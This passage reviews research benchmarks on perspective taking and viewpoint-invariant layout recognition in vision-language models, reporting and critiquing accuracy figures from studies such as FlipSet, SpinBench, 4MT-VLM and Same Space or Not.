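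SCOPE's strongest models are older than those in CueClash. *SpaceCast-Bench*, which asks models to predict spatial relations, includes results for some newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, 58.0%, 29.2 points below the human score. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 53.9% on camera-centred questions and 58.4% on world-centred ones, and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 45.7% and 49.9%. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but neither model did well on the camera-centred ones.

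## Testing judgements from someone else's viewpoint

A model can often answer questions about the camera's view by reading positions off the picture. This rarely works for questions about what is on another person's left, but many models still answer from the camera's viewpoint. Testers can show this fairly easily, but it is harder to tell whether a model used the wrong frame of reference or tried the right one and got the geometry wrong.

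### Level 1 and Level 2

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder published the best-known test of perspective taking in 1948. A child looks at a scene with three mountains and has to work out how it looks from another position. Young children tend to pick the view from their own seat, which Piaget called egocentrism.

Developmental psychologists have since divided the ability into two levels, and *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to design its tests. Level 1, which children acquire first, is knowing whether another person can see something, and Level 2 is knowing how it looks to them. Suppose a card lies on a table between Ana and Ben, and Ana sees a 6 on it. She needs Level 1 to know that Ben can see the card and Level 2 to know that he sees a 9.

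The levels also apply to positions. Judging whether a ball is in front of Ben or behind him is Level 1, because Ana only has to follow his line of sight. Judging whether it is on his left or right is Level 2, because the answer changes with how he is turned relative to her. Adults answer Level 1 questions quickly. They take longer to answer Level 2 questions as the angle between the direction they face and the direction the other person faces increases, as they would if they imagined turning into that person's position.

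### Photographs of people and rooms

Li and colleagues published ViewSpatial-Bench in May 2025 to compare judgements made from the camera's viewpoint with those made from a person's. It has about 5,700 multiple-choice questions on more than 1,000 scenes. For two of its five tasks, the answers come from coordinates recorded in scans of real rooms, as in the bookshelf example. The other three use photographs in which a person or animal fills at least a fifth of the picture. For most of these, a program estimated the angles of the head and body, and people checked the results.

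The table shows accuracy in percent. The GPT-4o scores are from 2025, and the scores for the two newer models are from *SpatialOPSD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Viewpoint | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is one object relative to another? | Camera | 25.2 | 41.5 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Which way is the person facing? | Camera | 26.1 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 31.6 |
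| Which way is the person looking? | Person in the picture | 24.6 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Where is something from the person's position? | Person in the picture | 31.1 | 40.9 | 48.5 | 74.3 |
| Where is an object for somebody standing at a second one and facing a third? | Imagined person | 26.3 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 38.9 |
| All questions | | 26.3 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 50.4 |

Overall, GPT-4o scored less than 9 points above guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 24 points above guessing. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over GPT-5 comes from one task, locating objects from the position of a person in the picture.

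Li and colleagues report in their abstract that models do reasonably well from the camera's viewpoint and worse from a person's, but the average score was lower on the camera tasks (33.2%) than on the person tasks (35.7%). This is because several models did worse than guessing on the second camera task. GPT-4o scored 19.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13.0% on about 1,000 questions, which is too far below chance to be bad luck. The models may have used a different convention from the answer key. If a man faces the camera, for example, some people would say he is facing forwards and others backwards. A model fine-tuned on similar questions later reached 87.7%, so the key is at least consistent enough to learn.

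The three tasks about where things lie give a fairer comparison. The ten untrained models that Li and colleagues compared averaged 38.4% from the camera's viewpoint, 13 points above guessing. They averaged 37.4% from the viewpoint of a person in the picture, 6 points above guessing, and 26.3% from an imagined person's position, the same as guessing. Relative to guessing, the models did best from the camera's viewpoint, but their average accuracy was low from all three.

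Researchers can measure how often the models answered from the camera's viewpoint by including an answer option that only this viewpoint produces, which is necessary because scores this close to chance can't show it.

### A card seen from the other side

FlipSet, the test in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, uses pictures of a toy monkey on the far side of a card printed with a string such as "81". The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options: the string turned upside down ("18"), the string as the camera sees it ("81"), a lookalike ("78") and an unrelated string ("87"). There are 28 strings, each shown with its options in 12 different orders.

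The 103 models, all publicly available and mostly open-weight, averaged 8.96% correct, and the best scored 33.9%. The paper's introduction gives 75.88% as the share of errors that matched the camera's view, but the results section gives it as the share of all answers. The results section must be right, because the percentages for correct, camera, lookalike, unrelated and invalid answers add up to 100%. About 83% of the errors therefore matched the camera's view, a stronger bias than the introduction suggests.

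The answer key treats the card as if it lay flat between the camera and the monkey, so that the monkey sees the string upside down. But the paper describes the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would then see a blank card, or a mirror image if the card were transparent. In one published example, the card shows "q" and the key gives "b". DeepSeek-VL-7B chose "p", which is how a "q" looks through the card from behind. Some of the errors that don't match the camera's view may therefore be reasonable readings of the picture. Answers that repeat the string as the camera sees it are wrong on either reading, so they are still evidence of egocentric bias.

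#### The control experiments

In the FlipSet study, 24 of the models also did two simpler tasks with the same pictures. One tested whether they recognised that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, and they averaged 90.4%. In the other, they had to turn the string by 180 degrees, with no mention of the monkey's viewpoint, and they averaged 26.1%, barely above the 25% for guessing. The same models averaged 10.3% on the full task.

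The team concludes that the models have the component skills but can't combine them. They reason that a model's score on the full task should be about the product of its scores on the two simpler tasks, and 22 of the 24 models scored lower. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 100% on recognising the difference and 50.5% on turning the string, but only 33.9% on the full task.

The expected score is too high, though, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-72B can turn 34% of the strings. If it guesses the rest on the rotation task, it will get a quarter of them right and score 50.5%. If it picks the camera's string for the rest on the full task, it will get none of them right and score 34%, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation for InternVL2.5-38B gives 35%, and it scored 31.0%. The shortfall for these two models can therefore be explained without any special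 difficulty in combining skills, if they could turn some of the strings and fell back on the camera's view for the rest.

The average of 26.1% also suggests that most of the 24 models could hardly rotate the strings. If so, they would have failed the full task even if they had always used the monkey's frame.

### Accuracy at different angles

FlipSet uses only one angle, 180 degrees. Prunty and colleagues vary the angle in the Rotating Figure Task, which shows a room from above with a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor and a person standing in the room, facing any direction. An arrow shows which way the person is looking, because models had trouble seeing this in early trials. Four OpenAI models answered questions about 15,000 of these pictures. Two of them, o3 and o4-mini, reason before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do not.

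The Level 1 question was whether the person could see the symbol. o4-mini scored 98 to 99% when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, and 81 to 83% in between. The Level 2 questions were harder. The table shows accuracy in percent, by how far the person is turned away from the viewer's direction. The last two rows are calculated, as explained below.

| | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
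|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, which symbol the person sees | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| o4-mini, which symbol the person sees | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, on the person's left or right | 78 | 59 | 44 | 19 |
| o3, on the person's left or right | 61 | 56 | 50 | 66 |
| o3, which symbol is on a given side of the person | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |
| *Always using the picture's left and right* | *78* | *50* | *50* | *22* |
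| *Swapping left and right if the person faces down the picture* | *78* | *50* | *50* | *78* |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell steadily as the person's direction moved further from the viewer's, as it would if the model reported the symbol as it appears in the picture. On the separate questions about symbols and sides, the reasoning models did better when the person faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way than at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think these models used a shortcut, reversing left and right (or turning a 6 into a 9) when the person faced the opposite way, without rotating the scene.

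Such a shortcut fails when the person faces a direction between up and down the picture. If they face up, their right is the picture's right. If they face down, their right is the picture's left, so swapping left and right gives the correct answer. But if they face the right-hand edge, a symbol on the floor ahead of them is further right in the picture than they are, whether it lies on their own left or right. Symbols on their left appear higher in the picture, because their left is towards the top. A model that uses only left and right in the picture can't distinguish the two cases, even if it swaps them.

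The calculated rows place the symbol 25 degrees to one side of the person's line of sight. That angle is a guess chosen to fit GPT-4o's scores, but any angle below 45 degrees gives the same general shape. GPT-4o's scores follow the first calculated row closely, so the model seems to have used the picture's left and right nearly every time. The scores of o3 have the same shape as the second row but are lower at both ends, perhaps partly because o3 often gave invalid answers.

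An angle of 180 degrees was among the easiest for the reasoning models, but people take longest to respond at that angle, when the other person is turned furthest from them. It should therefore be the hardest angle for a model that rotates the scene as people do.

Misreading the picture could still explain part of the dip in the middle. Models had trouble naming the wall the person faced, especially when the person faced a corner, though the question is ambiguous in that case. Testing the transformation by itself requires removing the picture.

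### Viewpoint changes described in words

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) is a series of tasks that lead up to perspective taking. The simplest tests whether a model can recognise the same car from different sides. Others cover the relation between two objects in one picture, the direction an object moved or turned, which photograph shows an object's left side, and how an object looks after a given rotation. The hardest involve a table with several objects on it, seen from a new side. The benchmark has 2,739 questions. People averaged 91.2%, and the best of the 43 models, GPT-5, scored 78.5%.

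Many questions have only two options, so Zhang and colleagues also adjust scores for guessing. An adjusted score of 0 means chance accuracy, 1 means every answer is correct, and a negative score means worse than chance. On two-option questions, an adjusted score of 0.5 corresponds to 75% accuracy.

Some of the perspective questions state the original layout in words. In one, the meat can is closer to the viewer and the pudding box is farther away, and the model has to say which appears on the left from the left side of the table. Someone looking across the table from that side has the original far edge on their left, so the answer is the pudding box. In other versions, the model has to get the layout from the picture. The results table shows adjusted scores for both.

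| New viewpoint | Original layout | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite side | Stated in words | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Opposite side | Picture only | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Left or right side | Stated in words | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Left or right side | Picture only | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.34 | −0.06 |

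All four models could swap "closer" and "farther" for a viewer on the opposite side, at least when the text described the layout. None came close to people when the viewer moved to the left or right side, even with the layout described in text. GPT-4o fell from a perfect score to slightly below chance. Because the text gave the layout, these mistakes can't come from misjudging the picture. The models have trouble with the transformation itself, mostly with quarter turns.

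SpinBench also tests the choice of reference frame. It shows two photographs of a person's face, before and after a turn, and asks which way the person turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adjusted scores were 0.94 (97% accuracy) for the viewer's perspective and −0.66 (17%) for the person's, so it gave the viewer's answer nearly every time. GPT-5's accuracy was 81% and 78%. Human participants had a higher adjusted score from the person's own perspective (0.61) than from the viewer's (0.25). The viewer's version seems to confuse people too, so a low score on it shouldn't count heavily against a model.

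#### The same turn in three formats

Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026), in *CVT-Bench*, test viewpoint changes in steps of 45 degrees. A model receives one view of a scene and has to say how pairs of objects would lie relative to each other from up to ten viewpoints, including the original one and one from above. The scene comes in one of three formats:

- the image, with a tag on each object
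- a list of the objects and the rectangles they occupy in the image, without the image itself
- a scene graph, which adds to that list how every pair of objects lies in the original view.

The scene graph reduces quarter and half turns to lookups that don't require a picture. After the viewpoint moves a quarter turn to the left side of the scene, whatever was farther away is now on the left, and whatever was on the right is now farther away.

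Scores range from 0 to 100, with penalties for both wrong and missing relations. In computer-generated scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.2 from the image and 89.6 from the scene graph, so it had little trouble seeing the objects. Qwen 3.5's open-weight version scored 71.8 from the image and 85.9 from the scene graph, so much of its difficulty was in reading the image. Errors remained with both formats. Three people who answered about 180 questions of this kind scored 84.9, so the best model may already match people on single computer-generated scenes.

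Accuracy dropped most near 90 and 270 degrees and partly recovered at 180, as in the Rotating Figure Task. For quarter turns, Vellamcheti and colleagues found that 74 to 82% of wrong answers matched the simpler relation for 0 or 180 degrees, and only 4 to 8% matched an alternative equally far from the correct answer. The pattern held for all five models and all three formats. This is good evidence that models keep or reverse the original relation when they should exchange left and right for near and far.

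CVT-Bench also shows that models can give contradictory answers about the same layout. When a prompt held 20 scenes with their questions instead of one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from images fell from 94.2 to 68.2, and the share of its sets of answers that described a possible arrangement of objects fell from 97% to 1%. Padding a prompt with irrelevant text of the same length had a much smaller effect, so the other scenes caused most of the decline.

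### Stronger and newer models

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of strong models. Its framework, EASI, runs eight spatial benchmarks with the same prompts and adjusts the scores so that guessing gets 0. On this scale, GPT-5 averaged 43.1 and people averaged 86.4. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model on seven of the eight benchmarks.

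Perspective taking was the most widespread weakness. Cai and colleagues found large gaps between people and the best model on 18 perspective-taking subtasks, up to 80 points in one benchmark. However, they define perspective taking as any reasoning across viewpoints, including matching objects between two photographs and working out how a camera moved. Many of these questions involve no other person, so the gaps are weaker evidence about entity-centred frames than they first appear.

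In a later ranking on the same eight benchmarks, SenseTime's *Scaling Spatial Intelligence* puts its own SenseNova-SI-1.3 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. SenseTime researchers also developed EASI, and they trained this model heavily on spatial questions. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that such training took an earlier version past GPT-5 on perspective taking. In one of SenseTime's examples, Gemini 3 Pro had to locate a man with glasses from the viewpoint of a man without them. It answered "right", which matched the camera's view, but the correct answer was "left". One chosen example does not show how often this happens, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of such questions correctly on ViewSpatial-Bench.

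Scores for models from 2026 are scattered and hard to compare. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 31.4% on perspective questions, while people scored 91.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 35 questions, so GPT-5.4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 16 to 47%, but even 47% is far below the human score. On *SpaceCast-Bench*, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 39.4% on questions in an object's own frame, lower than on camera-centred and world-centred questions. Another version, GPT-5.6-sol, averaged 67.5 over five spatial benchmarks in *SpatialBrain* (2026). Three of the five are also in EASI, but this average isn't adjusted for guessing and mixes many skills, so it can't be compared with GPT-5's 43.1.

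### Knowing what someone sees and acting on it

The Director Task tests whether a model uses what it knows about another person's view. In Prunty and colleagues' version, the model faces a grid of 16 cells with a director on the other side. Some cells have a solid back, so the model can see into them but the director can't. If the director asks for the smallest star and the smallest one is in one of these cells, the model should pick the smallest star that the director can see.

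This task requires only Level 1 perspective-taking, but o3's accuracy fell from 97% to 37% when a hidden object matched the instruction better than the correct one. o3 did much better with left and right. It scored 77% when the director asked for the "leftmost" or "rightmost" object "from my point of view", compared with 85% for "topmost" and "bottommost", which are the same from both viewpoints. o4-mini scored 11% on left and right, even though the instruction specified the viewpoint, and 76% on top and bottom. Accuracy was higher when the grid was given as text instead of an image, but the pattern was the same, so misreading the image isn't the main explanation.

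*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports results for nine newer models on a similar task, with 12 trials each. The models moved the block that only they could see in 77.8% of trials. Seven never chose correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 did so once, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so every time. In an earlier study, adults first reached for the object that only they could see on 24% of trials, and six-year-olds on 52%.

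Next, the experimenters asked the models what the other person could see before asking them to act. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0 to 12, and Qwen 3.5 Plus from 0 to 8. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. In another control, the correct block was also the obvious choice from the model's own view. All seven models tested got at least 11 out of 12, so they had understood the instruction.

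### Wrong frame or failed transformation

A model that gives the camera's answer far more often than chance has seen the objects well enough to place them in the picture. We can't tell from the answer alone why it didn't answer from the other viewpoint. It may have ignored the words "from the monkey's point of view", or it may have understood them, failed to rotate the scene, and fallen back on what it sees. In either case, it would choose "81", the camera's answer, on FlipSet.

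The evidence suggests that models sometimes choose the wrong frame and sometimes fail to transform between frames. In the newer Director Task, four models could work out what the other person saw but didn't use it until asked about it. That looks like a wrong choice of frame, though the question may also have hinted at the answer. The task required no rotation, so it doesn't show that a reminder would fix left-right errors. In SpinBench, strong models got many quarter turns wrong even when the text stated the layout and the new viewpoint, which looks like a failure to transform. The two results come from different tasks and mostly different models, so they can't show which problem is more common in any one model.

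A tester could find out why a model gets such a question wrong by asking it the same question in stages. The person in the picture should stand side-on to the camera, because if they face it, a model can pass by swapping left and right. If the model answers from the camera's viewpoint, the tester asks whose viewpoint the question means and which way that person faces, then repeats the question. A model that now answers correctly had probably been using the wrong frame of reference. If it still fails, the tester states the positions of the objects in words and asks again. A model that can name the viewpoint and the direction, has the positions, and still gets the side wrong can't reliably convert positions from the camera's viewpoint to the person's.

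## Testing knowledge of a layout from a new viewpoint

Some spatial questions are world-centred, meaning that they don't involve anybody's viewpoint. Suppose a visitor has seen Ana and Ben's kitchen from the door and later looks at a photograph of a kitchen taken from the window. To decide whether it shows the same room, the visitor needs to know whether the same things stand in the same arrangement, but not what is on anyone's left. As with other allocentric questions, a correct answer doesn't prove that the visitor has stored a map.

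### The Four Mountains Test

*The 4 Mountains Test* (Chan, Gallaher and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known psychological test of whether people can recognise a place from a new viewpoint. In each of the 15 questions, a person studies a computer-generated landscape with four mountains for 8 seconds. After a 2-second pause, they have up to 20 seconds to pick the same place from four pictures. The correct picture shows it from another direction, and the other three show landscapes whose mountains differ in size, shape or position. The lighting, weather, colours and textures also change between the study picture and the options, so looking for the most similar picture doesn't help.

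The Four Mountains Test was designed to depend on the hippocampus. People with damage confined to the hippocampus did badly on it but relatively well on a version that tested perception instead of memory. Doctors are interested in using the test to detect Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus early. In the study that Chan and colleagues summarise, healthy people averaged 11.1 out of 15 and people with mild Alzheimer's dementia averaged 4.6, when guessing would give 3.75. People with milder memory problems averaged 5.8 if they had biological markers of Alzheimer's and 9.6 if they didn't.

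Scores correlated moderately with hippocampal volume (0.42) and somewhat more strongly with the thickness of the precuneus, a region at the back of the brain (0.55). *The human hippocampus beyond the cognitive map* notes that most, but not all, studies of patients with hippocampal damage found particular trouble with allocentric memory. *An association between human hippocampal volume and topographical memory*, a study of healthy young adults, defines the skill as recognising a place from its layout and leaves open how people do it. So even in people, a good score isn't direct evidence of a cognitive map.

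### A version for vision-language models

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test for VLMs, using 100 generated landscapes with four landmarks each. Each landscape comes in five versions with the same layout but different clues for telling the landmarks apart. In three versions the landmarks are objects, which differ in shape and colour in the first, only in shape in the second, and only in colour in the third. The fourth version has only bare peaks. The fifth places the camera in the valley with the peaks on the horizon, as in the clinical test.

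The camera moves round the landscape by 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees between the study picture and the options, and all four options are seen from the new direction. The lighting changes even when the camera doesn't move, so the 0-degree questions test basic recognition of the place, which the other questions also require.

Unlike the memory version used in the clinic, 4MT-VLM gives a model the study picture and the four options in a single prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. This makes the test more like the perception version, which people with hippocampal damage could do relatively well.

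#### Measuring how different two layouts are

Frey controls the difficulty by choosing wrong options whose layouts are a known distance from the correct one. For landscapes i and j, the distance is

D(i, j) = min over φ of (1/K) Σₖ ‖R(φ)pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ‖

K is the number of landmarks, pᵢₖ is the position of landmark k in landscape i, and R(φ) turns that position through the angle φ. D is the average distance between each landmark in landscape i and its counterpart in landscape j, after landscape i is turned by the angle that makes this average smallest. Two pictures of the same landscape from different sides have a distance of zero, because turning the layout makes them match exactly.

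Suppose a landscape has landmarks 30 m north, east, south and west of its centre. A second landscape is identical except that its northern landmark is 57 m from the centre. Turning the first landscape would move the other three landmarks out of place, so the best angle is zero and the distance between the two landscapes is 27 ÷ 4, or about 6.8 m. The distance between the first landscape and its mirror image, with east and west swapped, would be 30 m, because the formula allows turning but not reflection.

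In the main test, Frey drew the wrong options from the closest tenth of all landscape pairs, and the nearest wrong option was typically 6.8 m from the correct one. Two easier sets have the same questions and correct answers but use wrong options from the middle of the range (31.4 m) or the farthest tenth (42.8 m).

### Recognition at different angles

Frey tested sixteen models and one person on the same 100 questions, 20 for each camera turn. The table shows accuracy in percent on the main test, where guessing gives 25%.

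| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | All turns from 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 45 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 50 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 29 |
| All sixteen models | 61 | 32 | 21 | 15 | 23 | 23 |

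GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every landscape from the original direction but only 31% after a turn. Guessing on the 80 rotated questions would give an average score of 25%, with a standard error of 4.8 points, so Luna's 31% is compatible with guessing, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's 39% is clearly above it. Gemini 3.8 Flash also missed about a third of the questions without any turn, so rotation doesn't explain all of its errors.

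The models' average fell to 15% at 135 degrees, below chance. All sixteen models answered the same 20 questions at that angle and tended to fail on the same ones, so their 320 answers provide much less evidence than 320 independent answers would. After a rough correction for this, 15% is still about two standard errors below chance.

Choosing the option that looks most like the study picture would explain a score below chance after a 135-degree turn. Things on the right of the study picture then tend to appear on the left, so the most similar option is probably wrong. But the same habit should produce an even lower score at 180 degrees, where left and right swap completely, and the average there went back up to 23%. Frey suggests that the models may match the options against a mirror image of the study picture, which partly works for a half turn. That would fit the tests of perspective taking,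 in which models often swapped left and right instead of rotating the scene. However, the score at 180 degrees only returns to chance, so the evidence for mirroring is weaker here than in those tests.

#### Size, reasoning and instructions

Larger models were better at recognising the landscape but no better at recognising it after a turn. Accuracy without a turn rose from 30% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 75% for the 72-billion one, while accuracy with a turn fell from 29% to 20%. Six sizes of InternVL3.5, from 1 to 38 billion parameters, scored between 12% and 26% on the questions with a turn. A version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons at length before answering got 19% of these questions right, the same as the version that doesn't.

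Frey also gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B six sets of instructions for the rotated questions. One told it to imagine the landscape from directly above and work out where the camera would stand. Others told it to rotate the scene mentally and check the clockwise order of the peaks, or to locate everything relative to one distinctive peak. Scores ranged from 13.8% to 23.8%, all below chance.

This is weak evidence about instructions in general. Frey tried them on only one model, which did not improve significantly even when the wrong options were much easier to rule out. The prompts also asked for a few sentences of explanation, which left little room to work out four positions in writing. A stronger model allowed to write more might benefit from the instructions.

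### A coarse map, or something simpler

Two models did much better when the wrong options were less similar. When the typical distance to the nearest wrong option rose from 6.8 to 31.4 m, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 39% to 85% on the rotated questions and GPT-5.6 Luna from 31% to 55%. None of the five open-weight models for which Frey reports this comparison changed significantly. Frey concludes that VLMs have a map of the landscape, but one too coarse to separate similar layouts. A model with no information about the layout could not have gained 46 points, so Gemini 3.8 Flash at least must have some information about the layout that it can use after the viewpoint rotates.

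Changing the number of landmarks gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy after a turn rose from 15% with one landmark to 75% with six. Frey attributes the gain to the typical distance to the nearest wrong option, which rose from 0.9 to 28.6 m. The distance is small with one landmark because turning the landscape can always match that landmark's direction, so the options differ only in how far it is from the centre. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised all the six-landmark scenes without a turn but only 19% after a turn.

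The 31.4 m figure comes from the middle of the range, so it is about how much two of these landscapes differ on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash can usually tell a place from a typical different one, but usually can't tell it from a close lookalike. The distances in metres are hard to apply elsewhere. If every landscape were ten times larger and the camera ten times farther away, the pictures would look the same, but 31.4 m would become 314 m. So the figure doesn't mean that a robot using Gemini 3.8 Flash would confuse places less than 30 m apart.

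A model could do that without knowing any distances. Four distinguishable landmarks can stand in six different clockwise orders around the centre, and the order is the same from every side. A wrong option chosen at random has the correct order one time in six. A model that checked only the order, and guessed among the options that passed, would score about 78%, not far from Gemini 3.8 Flash's 85%. It would do much worse on close lookalikes, because most of them have the correct order. Knowing the order is a kind of cognitive map, but one without scale. To find out whether a model has a coarse map or knows only the order, a tester could use wrong options that move the landmarks a long way but keep their order. A model should be able to rule these out only if it has a coarse map.

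Frey also looked at which wrong options the models chose. Over 1,092 errors, they picked the wrong option nearest the correct one 30% of the time, the middle one 37% and the farthest 33%, whereas the person picked the nearest in 10 of 14 errors. A model with a rough sense of the layout should pick the nearest most often, so these results suggest that most of the models have no map of it at all. They are weaker evidence about Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main test, all three wrong options are close to the correct one, and a model with a coarse enough map could not tell them apart. A question with one near and one far wrong option would test this better.

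The comparison with people rests on a single participant, who scored 86%. Scores on the clinical test vary widely between people. Michallat-Bragg, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the sensitivity of episodic and spatial memory tests*, gave it to over 300 healthy adults, and those aged around 51 did clearly worse than those around 21. The participant also received more helpful instructions than the models did. The participant was told that the wrong options contained the same landmarks in a different arrangement, seen from the same direction as the correct one, while the models were told only that the other options were different landscapes. One good score shows that the questions are answerable, but not how far behind people the models are.

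Frey's sixteen models don't include the strongest ones either. They include GPT-5.6 Luna but not the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra, which was already available by late September.

### Finding the picture that doesn't fit

Another way to test knowledge of a layout is to change the scene and see whether a model notices. In the simplest design, the model compares two pictures. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) asked models to find the object whose positions in two views were inconsistent with a single, unchanged scene. The models did much worse than people.

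Two pictures of the same scene can differ without contradicting each other, because an object in one may be in a spot that the other camera can't see. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify real contradictions. An image generator adds something to one of two pictures, in a place that the other camera either can or can't see. The edit creates a contradiction only if the other camera can see that place. A model that reported a contradiction whenever the pictures differed would get half of the 300 questions right.

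*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four pictures of a simulated room, because with only two a model could detect an inconsistency but not tell which picture is wrong. Three show the room as it is, from different places, and one shows it after a change. The model has to find the changed one. In one question, a basketball appears in two of the pictures and is missing from the other two. The answer is the picture that shows the spot where the ball should be, but no ball. The other picture without a ball doesn't include that spot.

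The benchmark has 1,000 questions and six kinds of change. The table shows percent accuracy for ten people, who together answered each question once, and for the two best of the six models. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Change to the room | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | 101 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 58.4 |
| An object's identity or appearance changes | 101 | 97.0 | 83.2 | 56.4 |
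| The room becomes its mirror image | 101 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| An object disappears | 101 | 98.0 | 61.4 | 42.6 |
| An object moves | 250 | 71.6 | 27.2 | 14.4 |
| An object turns | 346 | 76.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 83.3 | 39.7 | 24.2 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro did nearly as well as people when two objects swapped places, but far worse when an object moved or turned. A model can detect a swap by checking which object is next to which landmark. To detect that a chair has turned by 45 degrees, it has to work out which way the chair faces relative to the room (its allocentric heading, in Klatzky's terms) across several pictures, even though the camera's movement also changes how the chair looks. People also find these changes the hardest, but they still get about three-quarters of them right.

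The scores of 6 to 7% on turned objects are well below chance because the questions contain decoys. One of the unchanged pictures often looks different, for example because furniture blocks part of the view, and models tend to choose it. In a trial with 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the decoy with a clear frontal view of the object. GPT-6 Astra Pro then got every swap and every disappearance right, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The models could therefore see the changes, but they often mistook a change of viewpoint for a change in the room. Cao and colleagues designed the decoys after studying the mistakes of five other models, so the overall score of 39.7% measures performance on deliberately misleading questions. Models would probably do better on ordinary photographs.

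Cao and colleagues also checked the models' explanations. GPT-6 Astra Pro gave a correct answer with a real and sufficient reason 34.9% of the time. Across all six models, 404 of the 1,368 correct choices came with an invented or inadequate reason.

#### Supplying the camera's position

If models have trouble telling a moved camera from a moved object, it should help to tell them where each camera was. Cao and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra Pro on 100 of the questions, giving it each camera's position, direction and lens settings. It scored 61%, up from 24% originally. The 24% is misleadingly low, because Cao and colleagues chose the questions partly by how the model had answered them, including 76 that it had got wrong. It would probably have got some of those right on a second try without the camera information.

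A fairer comparison is with a new run in which the model got the same advice on how to compare the pictures but no camera data, and scored 40%. Adding the camera data raised its score on moved objects from 4 to 14 out of 20, and on turned objects from 3 to 7 out of 18. Its score on mirrored rooms stayed at 6 out of 15. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra Pro's trouble with moved objects lies mainly in working out the camera's pose, which models also did badly in tests of self-localisation from video. When GPT-6 Astra had to build its own three-dimensional reconstruction without the camera data, it got only 3 of the 20 moved objects right.

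#### Training on the same kind of question

Fine-tuning also raised scores. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 others set in different rooms. It scored 21.9% before training, 33.3% after training on the correct answers alone, and 41.8% after training on answers with explanations of what had changed. Training on the answers alone put the model only 3.9 points above the 29.4% it would have scored by always choosing the most common letter.

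Almost all of the improvement from the explanations was on turned objects, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 58.2%. But when Cao and colleagues showed each question with the pictures in four different orders, the better of the two trained models got only 11.9% of the questions right in all four. A model that had worked out the layout would give the same answer regardless of the order.

### Positions on fixed axes

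A model can find the odd picture without being able to locate the objects in the scene. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability more directly. Each scene has a central object with red, green and blue rods that point in the positive x, y and z directions. The model sees six pictures from around the scene and must determine, for each axis, whether a second object lies in the positive direction, in the negative direction or level with the centre. The rods are part of the scene, so the correct answer is the same in every picture.

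There are 27 possible answers, so random guessing scores 3.7%. In the hardest version, the second object can be anywhere and is seldom exactly level with the centre, so a model that never answered "level" and otherwise guessed would score up to 12.5%. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the fifteen models. The last three columns come from an easier version with flat views from the front, side and top, in which Zhang and colleagues also turned the axes.

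| Model | One picture | Six pictures | Flat views, usual axes | Axes turned 135° | Axes turned 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 2.0 | 19.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 46.3 | 79.0 | 37.0 | 72.0 |
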